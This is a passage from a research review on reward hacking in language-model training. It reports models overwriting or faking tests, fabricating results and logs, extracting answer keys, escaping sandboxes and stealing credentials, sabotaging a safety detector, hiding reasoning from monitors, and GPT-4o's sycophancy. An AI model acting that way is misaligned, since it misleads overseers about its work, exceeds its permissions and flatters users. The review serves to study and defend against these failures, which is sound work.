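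| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |

Eight models trained without reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) produced no shortcuts, and Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts. The two OLMo models are a better comparison because their developers trained them the same way, except that OLMo-3.1 got more reinforcement learning. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it used more reasoning effort, but the share of hard puzzles it solved with a real rule rose from 8% to 44%, so most of the extra computation probably did not go to cheating.

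Some of GPT-5's shortcuts were written as rules but only listed particular cars by name. Helff and colleagues suspect training encouraged the model to conceal these shortcuts. But the instructions asked for a rule, which may be enough to explain the format.

### When honest rewards are scarce

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) followed an exploit from the first training step. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing all its tests. The models could also overwrite the tests, although their instructions never suggested it.

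Both models tried to overwrite the tests from the start and mostly failed. For about ten steps, many responses replaced the tests with new ones, but these were real checks that the model's own program couldn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models turned to solving the problems, with little success. They then went back to overwriting the tests, this time with versions that could not fail, and soon most of their responses did this. The same sequence appeared in all five random seeds for both models.

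Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because they got so little reward from correct solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to hacking, but Llama solved fewer and did return to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking. This test is stronger because it changes how much reward is available from correct solutions without changing the problems.

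Hacking the tests left Phi-4-mini much worse at solving problems than a copy that had never had access to them. After training, it overwrote the tests on 99.9% of new problems when it could. When it couldn't, it solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for the copy.

Finished models show a similar pattern. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as analysing logs and training a small classifier. One agent that was supposed to train and evaluate a model inferred that the automatic check never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file and made-up accuracy figures. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks, which offered the same opportunities to cheat but took about twice as many steps to solve honestly. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The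 increase for any one model that started near zero could be chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain an increase in all 13.

Rates also jumped when a chain of tasks grew to five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against hidden data, so the agents could no longer confirm their own work.

Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The 0.6% represents only one or two exploits, and the models differ in other ways too. Still, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and it appeared in all four families of tasks.

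### False success in self-improving systems

In a self-improvement loop, later versions can build on a false success. This happened in 2025 with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that edits its own code. Sakana AI, which developed it with university researchers, reported that an agent had falsely logged that its code had passed unit tests, when it had never run them. The agent later read its own log as evidence that its changes worked.

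The developers then asked the system to reduce such false reports, and scored it with a function that looked for special markers in the agent's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions, so that the function had nothing to detect. The developers could trace what happened because the system kept a record of every change.

Sakana AI had a similar problem with the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write code for graphics chips. In February 2025 the company announced that some operations ran 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that at least one of the publicized programs was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let some programs avoid the correctness check, and revised its claims. A search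 for faster code is especially prone to this error because a program that skips the calculation usually runs faster than one that does it.

Models also gamed their verifiers in early experiments with *Maco-RL* (2026), a method for training agents on a mixture of tasks. They recovered real fixes from a project's version history or copied working code from leftover files. They did this in training and on two public benchmarks, so the flaw would have inflated both the reward and the test scores. The developers deleted the leftover material and restored protected test files before scoring.

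Agents also commonly cheat on machine-learning work when an easy shortcut is available. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with shortcuts planted in synthetic data-analysis tasks, seven frontier agents hacked the reward in 57.1% of runs, often submitting results they had recognized as invalid. Explaining the task more clearly will not do much to stop an agent that knowingly submits an invalid result, and prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Thaman's much lower rates come from older models and tasks with no planted shortcuts, so neither benchmark indicates how often agents cheat in actual research.

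### What cheating does to measurements

Cheating can make a frontier model's abilities hard to measure. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. On METR's standard agent harness, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested before. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

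The estimate therefore depends on what the evaluators do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these is a sound measurement, and METR doesn't treat them as such. Counting the cheating attempts as failures understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes mixes software skill with skill at breaking tests. METR concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve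 the report before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Public benchmarks may have the same problem, though less visibly. In the first version of his audit, Rajan examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that human reviewers had rated equally difficult, the models' success rates were 14.1 percentage points higher on those whose tests he had found to be exploitable. The scores overstate how many problems the models solved, but the gap doesn't show that the models cheated on purpose, since weak tests also pass honest mistakes.

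### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggested that learning to cheat on programming tests can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to follow safety rules, although nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

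Ordinary safety training, in which people's preferences supply the reward, only partly repaired the model. It behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks. Changing the training instructions worked better. Prompts that strictly forbade reward hacking led to the most misbehaviour elsewhere, and prompts that allowed it led to far less. According to Anthropic, a model that cheats against instructions also learns to break rules more generally, whereas a model with permission to cheat does not. The company calls allowing reward hacking in this way inoculation prompting and, according to The Decoder, already uses it to train Claude.

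Inoculation limits how far hacking spreads to other behaviour, but it does not make the reward accurate. A model given permission to exploit the tests can still earn high scores without learning the task. In separate experiments, Anthropic also found it hard to predict which prompt would work best, and in some cases the method became less effective with longer training.

Researchers elsewhere have reproduced the cheating more reliably than its spread to other misbehaviour. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most training settings, but misbehaviour averaged at most 6.4% across six tests in the worst runs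 they listed.

In another version of the experiment, the models first learned about the exploits from about 70,000 invented documents. Both Olmo models then hacked the reward, and their misbehaviour rates rose to between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, which measured willingness to frame a colleague. The documents may be partly responsible, because two of the four models misbehaved more after learning from them, before any reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another case where hacking did not lead to severe misbehaviour. There is a risk that reward hacking spreads to other misbehaviour, but this seems to depend on the model and on what it has learned about cheating beforehand.

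Anthropic's most recent evidence comes from a much larger model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. One test simulated an incident reported by OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In that test, the model used Hugging Face to try to fetch the answer key and also tried to take over the grader. The version from before this training never made an unauthorized attack.

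Unlike the model in the 2025 study, this one showed no sign of sabotaging research, and it appeared to behave well when there was no clear grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues interpret it as a model that will do almost anything for reward on its current task. They tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent real incidents. The experiment shows what could happen if a developer neglected its environments, but not how much hacking took place in the training of any released model.

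### Defences

The simplest defence is to remove opportunities to cheat. Thaman tested the same models in an ordinary environment and in a hardened one with protected grading files, stricter output checks, verification of each step and less access to files. Hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate barely changed (83.2% versus 82.8%), so the agents could evidently solve most of the tasks without exploits. No single change achieved the full reduction. Protecting the grading files and tightening the checks cut exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access cut them by 36.9%.

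These figures come from finished models, and training would be a harder test. At an exploit rate of 0.8%, a batch of 256 responses would contain about two exploits, and GRPO would reinforce any that earned a reward. Thaman's rules also detect only known kinds of exploit, and Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler ones, unless developers keep updating it.

Developers can also attack the verifier before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, a standard software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of unusual or faulty inputs. If the verifier rewards a faulty answer, developers can fix the verifier before a model learns to produce such answers. However, fuzzing can find only flaws that its inputs trigger, and a model in training may produce answers that the fuzzing did not cover.

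For flaws that nobody has found, Wu and Tang tried to detect hacking inside the model. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut, and measured how the model's internal activity differed between them. During training, they reduced the reward of any response that scored above its group's average on this measure. The better of two versions gave these results:

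| Model | Overwrote the tests, no defence | With an LLM judge's penalty | With the internal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 31.6% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 23.6% | 15.1% |

Phi-4-mini also recovered most of its programming ability, solving 12.0% of new problems instead of 1.2%. A model denied access to the tests during training did better on both counts, solving 15.2% and overwriting the tests on only 2.5% of problems when it later had the chance. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting access is usually easier. Their method would be more useful against an unknown exploit, but they tested it on only one exploit, in runs of 200 steps. With longer training, a model might learn to hack without triggering the measure.

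Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to catch cheating. In Thaman's tests, models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits, usually as an efficient way to finish the task. A monitor that relies on such statements would miss the other 28%. Golechha and colleagues found that one of their models often worked through an honest solution in its reasoning but then submitted a hack. This happened more when training heavily penalized the model for moving away from its original version.

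If developers punish a model for revealing its plans, it may learn to conceal them. METR therefore credited OpenAI with avoiding training against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. It was also somewhat reassured that the model cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse behaviour too. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

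Tests before release have missed serious cases. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its audits had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The company has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted targets. Any model that succeeds must have gone outside them, so evaluators don't have to work out whether it followed the rules.

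## When the reward metric measures the wrong thing

Protecting the tests and hiding the answer key make a score harder to fake, but they do not help if the score accurately measures the wrong thing. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The agent scored highly but lost every race because it circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again.

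*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) discusses the circling boat alongside an imagined household robot that stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. A waterproof sensor would solve the robot's problem, but the boat's points were already counted correctly, so its designers would have to reward something else, such as finishing position.

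To tell these faults apart, developers can have a more reliable judge apply the same rule to the same response. If the grade changes, the verifier made a mistake. If it stays the same and people still think the response is bad, the rule needs changing.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal condition for a proxy that can never mislead. Write $V(\pi)$ for the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if some pair of policies satisfies

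$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi) > V_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are unhackable. Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
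| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. In the first row, a policy that tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and does nothing else, scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens generally. Over all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Language models choose their words partly at random, so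 they cannot easily avoid this result.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is very strict. It fails if a single harmful step exists anywhere, even one that training would never take. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some base policy, and counts optimization as hacking only if the true reward ends up below the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that correcting a proxy with feedback can rule out hacking in this sense, which guarantees only that the final policy's true reward is no lower than the base policy's.

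A system also cannot discover from its reward alone that the reward is wrong. In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

The boat's lagoon and the robot's shower are both states where the observed reward is high but the true reward is low. In a hypothetical mirror world, every true reward is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent must behave the same way in both worlds, so if it earns a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that if any combination of true reward and corruption is possible, every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

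Real designers know more than this theorem assumes. They can guarantee that some states have correct rewards, or let the agent learn from demonstrations and other evidence that bypasses the faulty sensor. Everitt and colleagues found that such evidence can sometimes remove the problem completely. They also studied agents that choose at random among high-reward options instead of always taking the highest, which helps if truly good states greatly outnumber corrupted ones.

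### How much optimization a proxy can bear

A flawed proxy is often useful up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that point lies for learned reward models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

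They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the optimized model's probabilities for its responses have moved from the starting model's. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, the gold score followed these formulas for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

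The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises, and $\beta$ sets how soon it starts to fall.

For best-of-n with $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the gold score is 1.6 at $d$ = 2, peaks at 2.5 at $d$ = 5, falls back to 1.6 at $d$ = 8 and returns to zero at $d$ = 10. The model at $d$ = 8 is therefore better than the original but worse than the model at $d$ = 5. By the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, hacking begins only beyond $d$ = 10, although further optimization lowers the gold score after $d$ = 5.

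Best-of-n covers this distance slowly because its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Reaching $d$ = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per question. The largest experiment by Gao and colleagues used 60,000, which gives a $d$ of about 3.2. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the peak would come at $d$ = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n.

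The simplest kind of noise in the proxy does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score on average. The gold score grows more slowly than the proxy but never falls, much as random verifier errors slow training without reversing it. A decline therefore requires either noise with a different distribution or a proxy with more systematic errors on the responses that optimization favours.

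A penalty for moving away from the starting model acted like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that model. Larger language models gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. These results concern the gap between the proxy and the gold model, which was itself a stand-in for people. Any gap between the gold model and what people want would be additional.

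Later work has supported the general pattern but has not settled the exact curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If $K$ is the divergence (so $K = d^2$), $M$ the number of comparisons behind the proxy, $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt and $\sigma$ the spread of true rewards, then the gain is at most

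$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

While $K$ is the smaller term, the limit rises in proportion to $d$, as in the early part of the older curves. After that, only more data can raise it, and the rise is slow. If every response were relevant ($p = 1$), going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit from 3.9 to 5.4 times $\sigma$. The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas real reward models generalize. Even so, the predicted form closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

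### Judges that misapply a rubric

Much of the recent evidence comes from tasks such as medical advice and creative writing, which have no answer key. Developers often score them with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response to a particular question. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first two earns 0.8. The same reward can have both a faulty verifier, if the judge marks a criterion wrongly, and a faulty metric, if the list omits something important.

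Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to separate the two. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited, and counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it:

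| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria. By the end, the model did not actually meet most of the criteria it newly appeared to meet. Both judges made similar kinds of mistake, but the strong judge made them about seven times less often. They credited responses that met only part of a criterion, read in claims that the response never made, or accepted something on the same general topic.

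Models exploit some of a judge's weaknesses sooner than others. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases by adding a bonus to the rubric score whenever a response had a certain feature. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses early in training, with a value below 1 meaning that it was less common in the successful ones.

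| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

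Within each task, the model discovered a bias sooner if the feature it rewarded often accompanied good work, probably because training on the rubric also reinforced that feature. Two further settings showed no hacking. Hacking could do a lot of damage. The score of the model rewarded for self-praise fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on a health benchmark, while the score of a model trained without a planted bias rose to 47.4. Monitors that read one response at a time missed three of the six cases. An agent that compared early and late responses found all six, five of them within 16 steps of the reference date.

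As in the experiments with planted keywords, a flaw that the model never encounters does no harm. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge built to accept any answer without a box around it. In one run, the model began exploiting this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. A model not seeded with unboxed answers produced only five of them in 76,800 samples and did not learn to exploit the flaw.

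Researchers usually detect this with a stronger judge that takes no part in training, but that judge can be fooled too. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as a gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the small judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies earned nearly full marks from them while their gold scores fell, much like the overoptimization curve. When the small judges had learned to reason from the gold judge's reasoning, the gold scores rose as well, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly.

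When Liu and colleagues read the outputs behind this apparent success, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to decline the task and add text that led the judge to rate this as the right response. It did so in all 100 examples they inspected. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick did not stop it. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

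*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLM judges also favour their own outputs, even when a program could check every criterion. Combining several judges reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

### Rubrics that leave things out

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether a strong judge was enough. They had the same three frontier judges compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

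A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to facts, disclaimers and formatting that should appear, and only about 9% to checking that claims were true or that something was absent. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should mention, but nearly impossible to list every way an answer can be misleading or bloated. During training, the model satisfied more of the criteria for what to include (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of those for what to avoid. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

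A better judge reduced the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues found that overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one. The remaining decline probably comes from the rubric, though they did not test this by changing its weights. They ran each setting once and relied on models for evidence about quality. Wang and colleagues note that LLM judges often favour long answers, so that bias does not easily explain a preference for the original model's shorter ones.

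Several remedies each address only part of the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor responses to a fixed list but cannot add criteria that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers given the rubric, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving midway through training, near the point where the frontier judges' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. But the measure is unlikely to show what the rubric lacks, because it tracks how well the model has absorbed the rubric.

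### User feedback and sycophancy in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed the rollout of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this case of misspecification in a widely used product.

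OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The clicks were accurate, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

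A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback is 20% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so the model learns to flatter even though neither signal has changed.

The checks before release also missed the sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured it. A small number of trial users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if the trials relied on the kind of feedback used to train it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

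The evidence that the thumbs signal caused the problem is incomplete. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, said that several changes may have contributed, and did not report an experiment that removed only this signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction would be a better target, but it would take longer to measure.

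### Goals that are hard to measure

Long-term usefulness is hard to reward because the evidence arrives late. The same is true of code maintainability. A program can pass every test today and still be hard to change next year, and nobody knows yet which changes people will want. Developers can measure function length or ask a reviewer for a rating, but a model can shorten its functions without making the program easier to understand.

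Research judgement is also hard to measure. Judging a choice of experiment requires comparing it with the experiments the researcher passed over, but a benchmark score covers only the work someone did, and nobody learns what the other experiments would have found.

Evidence that takes a long time to collect is also scarce. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. That threshold may not apply to other tasks, but a laboratory that finished 200 research projects a year would need a decade to record 2,000 outcomes. A proxy built on fewer outcomes would probably become misleading after less optimization.

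One reply is that people have never had perfect measures of these things, and that several partial measures with regular human review may be enough. The overoptimization curves partly support this, since the true reward rises at first even with a flawed proxy. A team that optimizes a little, checks the results and corrects the metric can stay on the rising part of the curve. Skalse and colleagues' strict condition does not apply to a process that people stop when it goes wrong.

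The reply is weaker if the measures share a bias. A rubric is already a collection of partial measures, and in the medical experiment most of them pushed toward longer answers. OpenAI also had several reward signals, automated evaluations, user trials and expert testers. How the measures combine also matters. In the invented example, a rule that every answer must score at least 0.7 on the main signal would reject the flattering answer no matter how much weight user feedback had. OpenAI similarly committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even if the metrics look good.

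Human review works best when the fault is visible in the output. Anyone who read the Llama policy's refusals could see that it had not done the task, although two strong judges had rated them highly. But a reviewer who reads a new piece of code may not be able to tell how hard it will be to change. For goals like ease of change, reviewers would have to return to a sample of accepted work months later, record how well it had met the goal, and use the results to revise the metric.

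## How the choice of data and tasks sets limits

Even a sound metric can only rank the responses a model produces on the tasks people give it, so the choice of data limits a self-improvement loop. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, largely determines which responses it can produce. The training tasks determine which skills it practises, and the reference answers determine which responses count as right.

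### Whether RLVR adds abilities

RLVR reinforces responses that the model has already sampled, so it may only make the model more reliable at things it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing how many problems models could solve within k attempts (pass@k) before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

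Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one on 50% of attempts and the other on 2%. Its average accuracy is 26%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the 50% to 90% and lowers the 2% to zero, average accuracy rises to 45%, but the model can now solve only the first problem, however many attempts it gets.

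Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained models had found anything new. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the problems the trained model solved were nearly a subset of those the base model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, though this check covered only two problems. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that one base model solved, its samples included at least one valid line of reasoning. Six training algorithms gave similar results, so the limit is not specific to GRPO. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise pass@k throughout, and the new ability came from that new data.

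Part of the reason is that the training algorithm uses only a few responses per problem. If the model's success rate on a problem is 2%, a group of eight responses contains no correct one 85% of the time. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can settle on a wrong approach to such a problem before the model has sampled the right one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls but dispute what this means. If one response in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of solving the problem in 256 attempts is

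$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1$$

More training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model's responses more alike, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the same problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, its accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

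A fall in the average can therefore hide gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems on which the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary training, although more problems stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight responses had failed, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Their method can learn from such problems because it gives wrong answers a reward of −1, whereas GRPO makes no update when every response fails.

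Chance accounts for some of the newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will still fail 256 times in a row 28% of the time. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, allowed for this in a comparison of 20 released models with the models they started from. Yang split each change in accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the change from completing an answer before the response reaches its length limit.
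- Reliability is the change from being right more often once the answer is complete.
- Reach is the score on problems where the starting model completed eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the starting model's score in the reverse cases.

Under tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing the answer accounted for 82% of the change, and the starting models closed most of that gap when they were allowed more tokens. Where the starting model already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five were confirmed when Yang resampled or read the solutions.

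These results favour the view that RLVR mainly improves reliability, at least for the open models that Yang examined. Most of them had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and they started from models that had already learned from long reasoning examples, so they may have had less to gain. Other evidence is more mixed. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k, but this loss does not appear on every benchmark. In *Beyond Pass@1* (2025), a model trained with ordinary RLVR beat its base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024, and fell behind only on the easier MATH-500.

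### Tasks just beyond a model's reach

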